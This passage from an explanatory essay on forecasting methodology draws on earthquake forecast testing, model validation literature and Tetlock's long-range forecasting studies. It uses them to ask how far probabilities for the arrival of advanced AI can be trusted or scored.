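We can try this on the first five years of the doubling curve. Its slope rises from 0.7 to 22 per year, so the bounds for year 15 are about 39 and 254. Steady doubling gives 32,768 and the logistic curve gives 970, both far above the upper bound, because both curves get steeper after year 5.

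An analyst might argue for plotting this kind of growth on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line. The observed slope then never changes, so the two bounds meet at 32,768, which is correct if the doubling continues. But if the five years of data come from the logistic curve, the same method gives bounds of about 25,600 and 31,600, while the true value is 970. The interval is narrow, but even its lower bound is more than 26 times the true value, because the curve later flattens more than it did in the first five years. The analyst has to choose both the scale and the limit on the slope, and the first five years of data fit either choice.

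For any measured trend in AI, a forecaster can state the assumption exactly, for example that the computing power used to train the largest models will never grow faster than in its fastest recorded year or slower than in its slowest. People can check this each year as new figures come in, but not in advance for the years that matter. The main reasons to doubt it are also the main points in dispute. AI that speeds up AI research could push growth above the observed range, and shortages of chips or electricity could push it below. Even if the bounds were correct, forecasters still wouldn't know how much computing power is enough for AI to do most work.

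### Predicting what nobody has measured

Engineers regularly predict things that nobody has observed, such as how a new building will behave in a storm. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) argue in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* that engineers are entitled to do this because they combine a theory they already trust with less reliable parts that they have tested separately. The laws of motion are the trusted theory, and they apply to any building. The description of how steel stretches is less reliable, but engineers can test it in a laboratory. Predicting the behavior of a building unlike any existing one is an extrapolation. Engineers are still using the steel model within the range they tested, however, if the building puts no more strain on its beams than the laboratory tests put on the steel.

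Oliver and colleagues propose that analysts first write a probability model of the possible errors in each less reliable part of the model. The analysts then fit the whole model to data and check whether all the observations are plausible under it. Finally, they ask whether the prediction depends on anything the checks didn't test.

They demonstrate this with a simulated weight on a spring. A damper slows the weight down, as a shock absorber does. The analyst has data for weights with masses of 1 and 2, and wants to predict the top speed of a weight with a mass of 5. Newton's second law is the trusted theory. The analyst's model treats the damper's resistance as constant, but in the simulated system the fluid in the damper warms up and its resistance changes. Oliver and colleagues consider what happens if the analyst starts with different amounts of knowledge:

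- An analyst who trusts the model completely finds that it comes close to the measurements for mass 1. But it leaves so little room for error that some of those measurements are wildly improbable under it, so it fails the check.
- An analyst who suspects the damper model, but doesn't know what is wrong with it, can allow for enough error to cover the data. This analyst still can't make the prediction with confidence, having no grounds for saying how the error will change with a heavier weight.
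- An analyst who has noticed the damper getting warm can reason that a heavier weight loses energy more slowly, so the temperature and the resistance should vary less. The data support this. The spread in resistance needed to explain them falls from 0.041 for mass 1 to 0.023 for mass 2. The model's prediction for mass 5 then gives a reasonable probability to the true top speed.

The last two analysts can use the same equations and data, but only one of them has a reason to expect the error to shrink.

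The estimate of asteroid risk has the structure that Oliver and colleagues want, with physics connecting small impacts to large ones. Stark makes a similar point about spaceflight, where engineers already knew a good deal about the properties of a spacecraft and its surroundings before the first crewed launch. People also build AI systems and can measure parts of the process, such as the cost of computing. But they have no theory as dependable as Newton's laws for predicting, from how a system is built, what share of human work it will be able to do. So AI forecasters are mostly in the position of the second analyst. They know that their models contain errors, but not whether those errors will grow or shrink as AI approaches the level in question.

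Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every test and still give a bad prediction if the real system contains a phenomenon that nobody has recognised. In that case, the analysts will have no sign that their tests were inadequate.

Sornette, Davis and colleagues are more hopeful in *Algorithm for Model Validation*. They respond to the geologist Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, who argued that nobody can validate numerical models of natural systems, because such systems are never closed and more than one model can fit the same results. Sornette and colleagues agree that nobody can prove a model true, but think people can reasonably trust it more with each test it passes. They want this to work even for catastrophes larger than any on record. In their scheme, each test multiplies the trust in a model by a factor above 1 if the model does well and below 1 if it does badly. The factor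 also depends on how far the test explores new conditions. Repeating an old experiment usually just adds to that experiment's sample.

Under this scheme, AI forecasters can earn some trust before advanced AI arrives, because every milestone they predict is a test. But when the conditions of a test don't overlap with those in which people will use the model, Sornette and colleagues leave it to experts to judge how much the test should count, and they expect experts to differ. If a model correctly predicts ten milestones, an expert who multiplies trust by 1.5 each time will end up trusting it 58 times as much as at the start. An expert who thinks milestones reveal little about the arrival of advanced AI might multiply by 1.05 and end up trusting it only 1.6 times as much.

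### The rabbit in the hat

David Freedman used to tell Stark that nobody can pull a rabbit from a hat unless someone has first put one in. Stark jokingly calls this a theorem and uses it to examine probability models, where the rabbit is the probability. If a model takes in historical rates and produces probabilities, its builder must have assumed somewhere that the process is random.

Stark illustrates the difference between a rate and a probability with a group of 100 people that includes you. If you hear that one of them will die next year, it seems natural to say that your chance is 1%. If you hear that one of them is called Philip, it seems silly to say that there's a 1% chance it is you, though the rate is still one in 100. The probability comes from the method of selection, which the rate alone doesn't reveal. If someone plans to draw lots and shoot the loser, your chance of being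 shot is 1%. If they plan to shoot the tallest person, one in 100 will still be shot, but nothing about the process is random.

The assumption can be easy to miss. A consultant modelled bird deaths from turbine collisions at a wind farm in California. Stark describes the model as treating each approaching bird as if it tossed a biased coin to decide whether to fly into the blades. Every bird had the same chance of heads at a given turbine, whatever its species or the weather, and the tosses were independent, although some birds of prey fly in groups. The consultant ended up asking what the model's coefficients were instead of how many birds the turbines killed.

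Computer simulation doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an analyst assumes that advanced AI requires 1,000 times as much of some resource as people use today, and that use will grow by a constant factor each year. The analyst doesn't know the factor, so the computer picks it at random between 1.5 and 3 for each run. Advanced AI arrives within ten years if the factor is at least 2.0, which happens in 67% of runs. If the range is 1.5 to 2.5 instead, the figure is 50%. If advanced AI requires a million times as much of the resource, the figure is 0% with either range. More runs would make each percentage more precise, but it would still depend on the analyst's assumptions about growth and the amount required.

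Stark concludes that people must check a model's assumptions in every application, and can't "borrow strength" from its success in one context to show that it will work in another. He especially doubts that judgment can replace data, and calls it "preposterous" to suppose that someone could produce a meaningful estimate of global temperature in 50 years, with its uncertainty, just by thinking hard. He allows that degrees of belief may work for personal decisions, such as how to bet one's own money, but sees no reason for other people to give them any weight.

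Bayesian statisticians can accept the remark about the rabbit without accepting Stark's conclusion. For Fortini and Petrone, statistics is about acting on incomplete information, and probability describes what someone knows. A Bayesian who puts the rabbit in the hat openly, by stating a prior and a judgment of exchangeability, has therefore done nothing wrong. When someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mix of colours, de Finetti's formula treats the mix as if someone had chosen it at random, but the Bayesian doesn't claim that anyone did. De Finetti wanted people to assign probabilities to observable events. "Advanced AI arrives before 2040" could be such an event, if people first agreed on what would count.

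Statisticians who disagree about one-off events can still agree about carrying a model into a new setting. Stark says that inferences from an invented probability model are "no better than the assumptions". In de Finetti's view, as Huttegger describes it, learning from past frequencies is justified only relative to the judgments a person brings to them. On either view, a forecaster cannot get a probability for advanced AI from the record on coins or insurance alone. The two disagree over whether the forecaster may add personal judgment and offer the result to other people as a probability.

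## What happened when such models were tested on earthquakes?

Scientists know less about earthquakes than about coin flips, but more than about the arrival of advanced AI. They understand part of the physics and have recorded many thousands of small earthquakes, but a large one may strike a given region only once in several generations. Seismologists have still published earthquake probabilities for decades, and some of those forecasts can now be checked because the periods they covered have ended.

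### The 70% estimate for San Francisco

In 1999, the US Geological Survey (USGS) estimated a 70% chance, give or take 10 percentage points, that an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater would strike the San Francisco Bay Area before 2030. An earthquake of that size can cause widespread damage. According to USGS's *Calculating the Earthquake Odds*, the group that made the estimate included more than 100 geologists, seismologists, geophysicists and mathematicians.

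The group modeled how often earthquakes of different sizes occur on the region's major faults over the long run. According to USGS's *Earthquake probabilities in the San Francisco Bay region* (1999), they based the model on geological and geophysical observations and required it to fit the movement of the tectonic plates. They then used the model's average rates to calculate 30-year probabilities. USGS's *Earthquake Probabilities in the San Francisco Bay Region* (2003) used new data and methods and lowered the figure to 62% for 2002 to 2031.

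The simplest way to get from a rate to a probability is to assume that earthquakes strike independently, once every *τ* years on average. The chance of at least one in *t* years is then

1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*).

On this assumption, a 70% chance over 30 years corresponds to one earthquake about every 25 years. The range runs from 60%, or one every 33 years, to 80%, or one every 19 years.

Stark objects to this step, as he does whenever someone automatically turns a past rate into a probability. If a region has had about one magnitude 8 earthquake per century, the standard method gives a 1% chance for each year. This treats earthquakes as random events with the same chance every year, but earthquakes cluster. Even if they were random and the chance were constant, the past rate would be only an estimate of it. One such earthquake in 100 years doesn't rule out an average of five per century, or of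 one per thousand years.

Freedman and Stark's *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009) argues that "standard interpretations of probability cannot be applied" to the 70%. Faults have no symmetry like a coin's, and the years from 2000 to 2030 happen only once. The number could be a degree of belief. But *What is the Chance of an Earthquake* (2018), a post on the blog Minimally Sufficient that summarises the argument for a reading group, asks why we should care about anyone else's degree of belief.

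In that summary, Freedman and Stark prefer to treat the 70% as a number inside a model, which may or may not correspond to anything in the world. A Bayesian could call it the experts' credence, but either way we'd want the model tested.

*Testing earthquake predictions* (Luen and Stark, 2008) explains that large earthquakes are too rare to show which of several competing models is right. Modellers therefore often estimate the frequency of large earthquakes from the number of smaller ones, using rules fitted mostly to data from other parts of the world. Those rules may not hold in an area as small as the Bay Area.

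The outcome in 2030 won't be strong evidence for or against the USGS model either. Suppose a rival model had given a 50% chance. If the earthquake happens, the USGS model will have given that outcome 1.4 times the probability the rival did. If it doesn't, the rival will have given that outcome 1.7 times the probability the USGS model did.

### Parkfield

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas Fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The last three produced very similar seismograph records, which suggested that the same stretch of fault was breaking each time. In 1985, the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast another within five years of 1988. An official review panel endorsed the forecast, and US Geological Survey scientists installed instruments around Parkfield.

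The forecast gave a 95% chance of an earthquake at Parkfield in a window that closed in 1993, but the next magnitude 6 earthquake there did not strike until 28 September 2004.

The window was narrow because Bakun and Lindh assumed, as CISN's *Comparison with the forecast* explains, that a nearby magnitude 5 earthquake had set off the 1934 earthquake early and that the 1966 earthquake had put the fault back on schedule. Moving the 1934 earthquake to 1944, where a regular schedule would put it, shows roughly how much this assumption matters.

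| | Actual dates | 1934 moved to 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in years | 24, 20, 21, 12, 32 | 24, 20, 21, 22, 22 |
| Average gap | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| Standard deviation | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Next earthquake, within two standard deviations | 1973 to 2002 | 1985 to 1991 |

With the actual dates, the forecast's range is almost five times as wide, and the 2004 earthquake falls only slightly outside it. The assumption about 1934 may have been reasonable, but it explained a single exception in a series of six earthquakes, and most of the forecast's precision came from it.

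LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* calls the result "sort of, but not exactly, a failure", because a 95% forecast should miss one time in twenty. Even so, the miss counts against the model. Someone who assumed that these earthquakes struck at random, once every 22 years on average, would have given about a two in three chance of no earthquake in the window. That is about 13 times the 5% chance implied by the official forecast.

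The same textbook compares the seismologists to a man waiting for a late bus. He may think the bus is more likely to come with every minute that passes, or begin to suspect that it has broken down. At Parkfield, a magnitude 6.7 earthquake near Coalinga, to the east, may have delayed the expected earthquake by changing the stress on the fault. But that earthquake happened in 1983, before the official forecast, so the forecasters could in principle have allowed for it.

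The 2004 earthquake did match the forecast in size and place. It broke the same section of the fault, but in the opposite direction from the previous three earthquakes and without the foreshock that came 17 minutes before those of 1934 and 1966. According to CISN, it wasn't late under newer models, which allow for much more irregular gaps between earthquakes.

Jackson and Kagan (2006) are more critical in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*. They argue that a simple model without any schedule would also have led people to expect such an earthquake, and that the original forecast was too vague in several respects. They also object that newer versions of the theory have more adjustable parameters, which makes them harder to refute. A forecaster who widens the window after a miss may well be correcting a real mistake, but will then need more earthquakes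 to show that the new version is right.

The instruments at Parkfield were still running in 2004 and recorded the earthquake in unprecedented detail, but they showed no obvious warning signs beforehand. In *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable, and recommended working to better predict where and how strongly the ground will shake.

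### Why one history can't settle it

Engineers use such predictions. A seismic hazard map with a 500-year return period shows the level of shaking that each place should exceed once every 500 years on average. By the formula above, about 10% of places on the map should exceed their level within 50 years, and 63% within 500 years. US building codes generally use a stricter standard, a level with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years.

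Several recent earthquakes, including those in China in 2008, Haiti in 2010 and Japan in 2011, caused much stronger shaking than the maps showed. Some critics blame the method, while others blame the inputs, since the Japanese earthquake broke a much longer fault than the mapmakers had considered. A third group says unlikely events sometimes happen.

Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018) tested how well an earthquake hazard map can perform when all its assumptions are correct. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, they invented a region, chose how often earthquakes of each size would strike it, and drew a hazard map from those figures. They then simulated 10,000 possible histories of shaking. After 50 years in a quiet region like northwest Europe, shaking had exceeded the level on the 500-year map at an average of 10% of sites, as expected.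 But in individual histories the share ranged from almost 0% to 90%.

The spread is so wide because one large earthquake shakes many sites at once. The sites are therefore not independent tests of the map, and the result depends mostly on whether a rare large earthquake strikes during those 50 years. Someone who lived through a history in which 90% of sites exceeded their level would naturally conclude that this perfect map was terrible.

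Bad maps can go undetected for the same reason. After 50 years in the quiet region, the team could not reliably detect a map that understated the shaking by as much as 93%, or one that overstated it by more than 200%. In a region 100 times as active, similar to California, a map's error could go undetected only if it was between 20% too low and 30% too high. Real maps are harder to judge because nobody knows the true rates and the faults are more complicated.

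Stark would rather not rely on such numbers. He thinks people understand buildings better than earthquakes, so they might ask how best to spend $10 million on strengthening a building instead of how to give it a 90% chance of lasting 100 years.

### Choosing the test in advance

In *Testing for ontological errors in probabilistic forecasting models of natural systems* (2014), seismologists Warner Marzocchi and Thomas Jordan argue that earthquake probabilities can be tested if scientists first decide what counts as a repeated trial. Before looking at the results, scientists choose a collection of events, some of which may not have happened yet, and judge them exchangeable after accounting for certain known differences. They make this judgment outside the model. The model must then predict a frequency for the collection, and scientists can reject the model if the observed frequency is too far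 from the prediction.

For example, suppose scientists choose 100 sites on similar ground, so far apart that no earthquake could strongly shake two of them. If a map gives each site a 10% chance of shaking above a stated level within 50 years, about 10 sites should exceed their level, give or take 3. Twenty or more would do so in only about one in 500 such tests. If 25 sites exceeded their level, the scientists could reject the map, even though no single site's result would have shown that it was wrong.

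The method also works when experts disagree about the right figure and might say only that the true frequency is probably between 8% and 12%. Marzocchi and Jordan call it an "ontological error" when the true frequency doesn't belong to the experts' distribution, and 25 sites out of 100 would be strong evidence of such an error.

This answers part of Stark's objection, because the scientists only have to judge that the cases are similar enough to count together, not claim that nature produces earthquakes by chance, like a deal of cards. That judgment can be wrong, so *Experimental concepts for testing probabilistic earthquake forecasting and seismic hazard models* (Marzocchi and Jordan, 2018) also discusses how to test it.

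To test the Bay Area estimate in this way, seismologists would also need forecasts for other regions. If they had a 70% forecast for each of 20 separate regions, they would expect earthquakes in about 14 of them, give or take 2. If only 8 had earthquakes, the forecasts would clearly have failed. But seismologists would have to wait 30 years and agree that the 20 regions were similar enough to test as a group. Forecasters of advanced AI have no such set of separate cases.

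### Eleven years of daily forecasts

Seismologists can collect results much faster by forecasting smaller earthquakes one day ahead. From August 2007 to August 2018, an international project, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, ran 27 models for California that produced 51,625 next-day forecasts. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) compares these forecasts with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or greater.

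The project left little room for hindsight. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how research groups submitted their code to a testing centre, which ran it every day without them. Each forecast used only earthquakes from before midnight, and the modellers couldn't adjust the parameters during the experiment.

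Most of the models rely on the fact that earthquakes tend to cluster. A typical one starts with a background rate of earthquakes for each small square of the map, raises the rate near every new earthquake, and lowers it over the following days according to a formula for how aftershocks become less frequent.

The main results are for the 21 models that forecast earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or greater. (The other six covered only magnitude 4.95 and above.)

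| What Bayona and colleagues compared | Models consistent with the observations |
|---|---|
| Total number, assuming independent earthquakes | 2 of 21 |
| Total number, allowing for clustering | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Location | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| Magnitude | 20 of 21 (95%) |

The first two rows differ only in how much variation the test allowed. One model expected 678 earthquakes over 11 years, and 579 occurred. If earthquakes were independent, the standard deviation would be about 26, and the model's error of 99 would be almost four times that. But more than a third of the earthquakes came in a single 20-month period, so they were clearly not independent. Bayona and colleagues therefore estimated the normal variation from historical records, and the model passed. The wider allowance is justified, but it makes the test easier to pass. By a simpler measure, 9 of the 21 models came within 20%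 of the actual number.

The models did worst on the days when people would most have wanted a warning. Every available forecast was too low on the days of the three largest earthquakes (magnitudes 7.2, 6.8 and 6.5) and on the first day of a swarm of moderate earthquakes near Brawley in 2012. Forecasts issued at midnight give a large earthquake a low probability unless the area is already unusually active. The models were much more useful once a sequence had begun. In the two weeks after most of the main events, more than 80% of them were consistent with the daily earthquake counts, although their forecasts stayed too low for the first two days after the magnitude 7.2 earthquake.

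Bayona and colleagues also compared the models with a benchmark that gives the same forecast every day. Between January 2009 and September 2010, a period with two of the largest earthquakes, the two best models beat the benchmark by about 5.85 on the logarithmic score for each square where an earthquake occurred. This means they gave what happened roughly 350 times the probability the benchmark did. But during the months around the Brawley swarm, even the best models had no statistically clear advantage.

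Luen and Stark's earlier work suggests some caution about such comparisons. They tested a simple rule that, after any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or greater, predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. Applied to worldwide records from 2000 to 2004, the rule correctly predicted about 5% of earthquakes, far more than it would have predicted if the earthquakes' times had been shuffled at random. It succeeded only because earthquakes cluster. The California benchmark also leaves out day-to-day clustering, so some of the models' advantage over it comes from the familiar fact that aftershocks follow earthquakes. An emergency service can still use a good estimate of how many aftershocks to expect.

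### From moderate earthquakes to great ones

The California experiment is real validation because its methods were fixed before anyone knew the outcomes. It supports using the better models to forecast moderate earthquakes in California over the next day, especially after a sequence has started. But it provides very little information about great earthquakes.

Earthquakes generally become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. By this rule, 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or greater should include about 60 of magnitude 4.95 or greater, 6 of 5.95 or greater, 0.6 of 6.95 or greater and 0.06 of 7.95 or greater. A model that overestimated the frequency of the largest group by a factor of three would predict about 0.2 of them in 11 years instead of 0.06. The most likely number is zero under either prediction, and none occurred, so the experiment couldn't reveal the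 error.

The one model that failed the magnitude test shows the same difficulty at smaller magnitudes. It gave more weight than usual to earthquakes between magnitude 6 and 7, but none of magnitude 6 or greater struck the part of California it covered during the test. Its modellers may have been wrong to give those earthquakes extra weight, or they may have been unlucky.

How far ahead a model forecasts also matters. Next-day models get much of their accuracy from earthquakes that have just happened. A 30-year forecast of a great earthquake depends more on how strain builds up along a fault and when the fault gives way, the kind of question Bakun and Lindh got wrong at Parkfield. Forecasting AI milestones a few months ahead differs in a similar way from forecasting the arrival of advanced AI.

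Seismologists check their long-range models against past earthquakes. In *Some thoughts on the testing phase of seismic hazard models*, Marzocchi (2024) warns that this shows only whether a model is consistent with the past. If the modellers used the same earthquakes to build it, they may have fitted it to chance features of the record. Seismologists can also test a model's parts separately, such as the forecast of which faults will break and the estimate of how the ground will shake. A failure in either part is a reason to distrust the whole model, but a model that forecasts the earthquakes correctly can still get the shaking wrong. National hazard models typically look 50 years ahead, so a full test of one published today would end in the 2070s and would cover only one 50-year sequence of earthquakes.

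## Can forecasting skill be measured for distant or rare events?

Seismologists can test the parts of an earthquake model separately, without waiting for the next great earthquake. Forecasts of advanced AI usually depend on someone's judgment as well as on a model, and judgment is hard to test in parts. The usual alternative is to grade the forecaster's past predictions. This works well for questions that resolve within a year, but it is much harder when the outcomes are decades away or the events almost never happen.

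### From one year to five

In his first large study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics to estimate probabilities. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, each specialist answered questions about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. A typical question asked whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. The three answers covered every possibility without overlapping, so a random guesser would be right a third of the time.

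The specialists in the study struggled to beat educated people from other fields and simple rules based on past frequencies. The study is famous for supposedly showing that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, which would be easier to beat, but Tetlock and his co-authors have since said that it didn't show this.

Tetlock's scores for calibration and for telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones worsened modestly as specialists forecast further ahead. Over one to two years, their probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by roughly 15 percentage points, and their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes. Over longer periods, mostly three to five years, the figures were 16 points and 13%. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, remarks that this decline is smaller than people suggest when they cite the study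 as evidence that accuracy falls toward chance within five years. But the forecasts had little accuracy to lose, since they accounted for only about 16% of the variation even over one to two years.

Tetlock next led the Good Judgment Project with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. The project won a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament produced more than a million forecasts on about 500 questions, and the project used the results to identify superforecasters, the people with the best records. Most questions resolved within one to six months.

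A few questions stayed open for longer. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at telling which outcome would happen. Superforecasters did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods. But it is weak evidence for forecasts ten years ahead, because ten years is almost ten times the longest of these horizons.

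### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked two small groups for much longer-range forecasts, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each country on a list would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and the results are in Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

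Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. They compared the forecasts with two simple rules. One rule always predicts no change. The other gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries that did change, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the average Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better:

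| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Actual rate of change for every case | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Both groups of people beat both rules, but this is less impressive than it looks, since an ordinary newspaper reader in 1997 could have said that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to test a nuclear weapon. Comparing specialists with non-specialists is more informative, because the non-specialists were well educated and read the same newspapers. For countries that went nuclear within 25 years, the specialists had given an average chance of 72% and the non-specialists 52%. For countries that did not, the averages were 9% and 13%. So the specialists were better at spotting the real risks and raised fewer false alarms.

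Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, and everyone's errors grew about two and a half times as fast with time. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how well each subject is understood. People know what a country needs to build a bomb and which countries have a programme and a powerful enemy, but nobody has an equally good account of when borders move.

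The study is small. Its 25-year nuclear results contain five cases in which a country went nuclear, but these come from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on the lists in both years. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero, and nobody can tell whether a particular zero meant 4% or one in a million.

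Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the errors and extended them to 100 years. After 100 years, the nuclear specialists would still beat someone who always says 50%, while the border forecasters would lose that advantage after about 50 years. But always saying 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25, which is worse than always saying "no change" on either subject, so beating it doesn't take much skill. Both results are also extrapolated from 25 years of data.

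Researchers can check one property of long-range forecasts without waiting, which is whether a person's answers for different periods fit together. If the chance of an event in each five-year period is *f*, and it stays the same whatever happened before, the chance of at least one event in *T* such periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

If the risk is constant, a 10% chance in five years becomes 41% in 25 years. People's answers were closer to this formula than to simple addition, which would give 50%, but those whose five-year estimate was 10% or more usually raised it by less than the formula implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate group on nuclear questions. That doesn't make the formula a good test for AI forecasts, because someone who expects AI research to speed up has a good reason not to assume a constant risk.

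### Why old forecasts are so hard to grade

Testing a new 25-year forecast takes 25 years, but forecasts that people made decades ago can be graded now. Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust the long-range forecasts behind its grants. He concluded that it is hard to learn much from the old forecasts.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This may well have come true if wide access means thousands of people, but not if it means billions. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody recorded the facts needed to check them. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources have figures for some years and not for 2000.

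Most forecasters also either didn't say how confident they were or used words that could mean almost anything. This vagueness may have done harm in 1961, when US military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against. Without probabilities, a grader can't tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time had expected to be right that often or had felt sure.

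A series of correct forecasts may be weak evidence of skill if the questions were easy, and old studies rarely compare forecasters with a simple rule or a group of ordinary people. Many forecasters also had no strong reason to be accurate, since nobody planned to check their work. Few of the studies were experiments, so most don't show which methods made forecasts better.

Open Philanthropy funded a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, which had further problems with grading. The graders treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, one forecaster predicted which large antennas would be in use for deep-space communication in 1985. The antennas were already in place by 1972, so the graders marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. Another forecaster predicted in 1978 that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure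 was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the graders marked this forecast wrong too because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

People can avoid most of these problems in new forecasts by writing precise questions, asking for probabilities, including a comparison group and deciding in advance who will judge the answers. They still have to wait for the results, and someone whose 25-year forecasts turn out to be accurate may have retired by then.

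### One nuclear war

Rare events make forecasting skill hard to measure for a different reason, and waiting longer only partly helps. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average estimate of 5%, and the others gave 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better.

Tetlock and colleagues calculated what the scores would have been if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. That single event would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a higher average penalty than the others on the logarithmic score (3.21 against 2.63) over the 10- and 25-year forecasts.

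The absence of a war also does not show which estimate was closer to the truth. The chance of 25 years without a war would have been 28% if the real risk was 5% a year, and almost 100% if it was negligible. So 25 peaceful years favour the lower figure by a factor of only about 3.6, and someone with good reasons for believing the 5% estimate could reasonably keep believing it.

### How many questions would it take?

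Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even testing forecasters on many different rare events, rather than just one, would not help to identify those who exaggerate small risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always states it, but G never goes below 1%, so G says 1% even when the truth is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each would have to answer around a hundred million questions for there to be a 95% chance that F has the better average logarithmic score. With the Brier score, each would have to answer around a trillion. They conclude that systematic exaggeration of small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

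To see where these numbers come from, call G's minimum *ε*, which is 0.01, and the true probability *p*. The two forecasters differ only when *p* is below *ε*, which happens on one question in a hundred. On those questions, F's expected advantage is about

*p* ln(*p*/*ε*) + *ε* − *p*

with the logarithmic score, and exactly (*ε* − *p*)² with the Brier score. Averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to *ε*, these come to *ε*/4 and *ε*²/3, or 0.0025 and 0.000033. Averaged over all the questions, including the 99% on which F and G agree, they are a hundred times smaller.

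Scores also depend on luck. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that a forecaster's score has a variance of about 0.1 across questions, so the average over *N* questions has a typical error of √(0.1/*N*). Reducing this error to the size of F's advantage takes about 160 million questions with the logarithmic score and about 900 billion with the Brier score.

But this calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, so most of the luck comes from questions on which they would have given the same forecast. If more of F's questions near 50% happen to resolve against the forecast, F's average score gets worse, although G would have done no better on them.

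Suppose instead that F and G answer the same questions and we look at the difference between their scores on each one. On 99% of the questions they give the same answer, so the difference is zero whatever happens. On the rest, where *p* is below *ε*, F usually scores slightly better because the event usually doesn't happen. Occasionally it does, and G scores better by a larger margin because it gave the event a higher probability. These occasional events account for nearly all the variation. The variance of the difference is about *ε*/4 for the logarithmic score and *ε*³/3 for the Brier score.

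For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, F's expected advantage must be 1.645 times the typical error of the average. The number of questions this takes is 1.645² (about 2.7) times the variance, divided by the square of the advantage:

- Logarithmic score: 2.7 × (*ε*/4) / (*ε*/4)² = 2.7 × 4/*ε*, or about 1,100.
- Brier score: 2.7 × (*ε*³/3) / (*ε*²/3)² = 2.7 × 3/*ε*, or about 800.

These are numbers of questions with a true probability below 1%. If such questions make up one in a hundred, we need a hundred times as many questions in total.

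| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for F and G | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| The same questions | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The choice of score makes a 10,000-fold difference in the first row but hardly matters in the other two. We can also see without a scoring rule why about a thousand questions on rare events are enough. If G says 1% on 1,100 questions and is right, about 11 of the events should happen. But their true probabilities average half a percent, so only five or six will.

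The test is even easier when the exaggeration is larger. Suppose one forecaster gives every event on a list a 1% chance and another gives each a one-in-a-million chance. If the list has 300 independent events and none of them happens, the first forecaster's estimates implied only a 5% chance of that result. Distinguishing one in 100,000 from one in a million this way would take about 300,000 questions, so the test still has a limit, but only at probabilities far below 1%.

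Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most existing track records, since most forecasters choose their own questions. To catch exaggeration, an organiser could give every forecaster the same list of questions, mostly about unlikely events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scoring pushes people toward high estimates, because the logarithmic score penalizes putting a risk far too low much more than putting it far too high. If a forecaster thinks the right figure for a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the average, about 0.5%, has the best expected score, and it is much closer to the higher figure. But 0.5% is also the forecaster's credence under the rules of probability, so the score doesn't encourage exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the score rewards the average, but suggest that the middle of someone's range may be closer to what we mean by their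 belief. Officials who receive a figure of 0.5% would want to know that it came from two such different possibilities.

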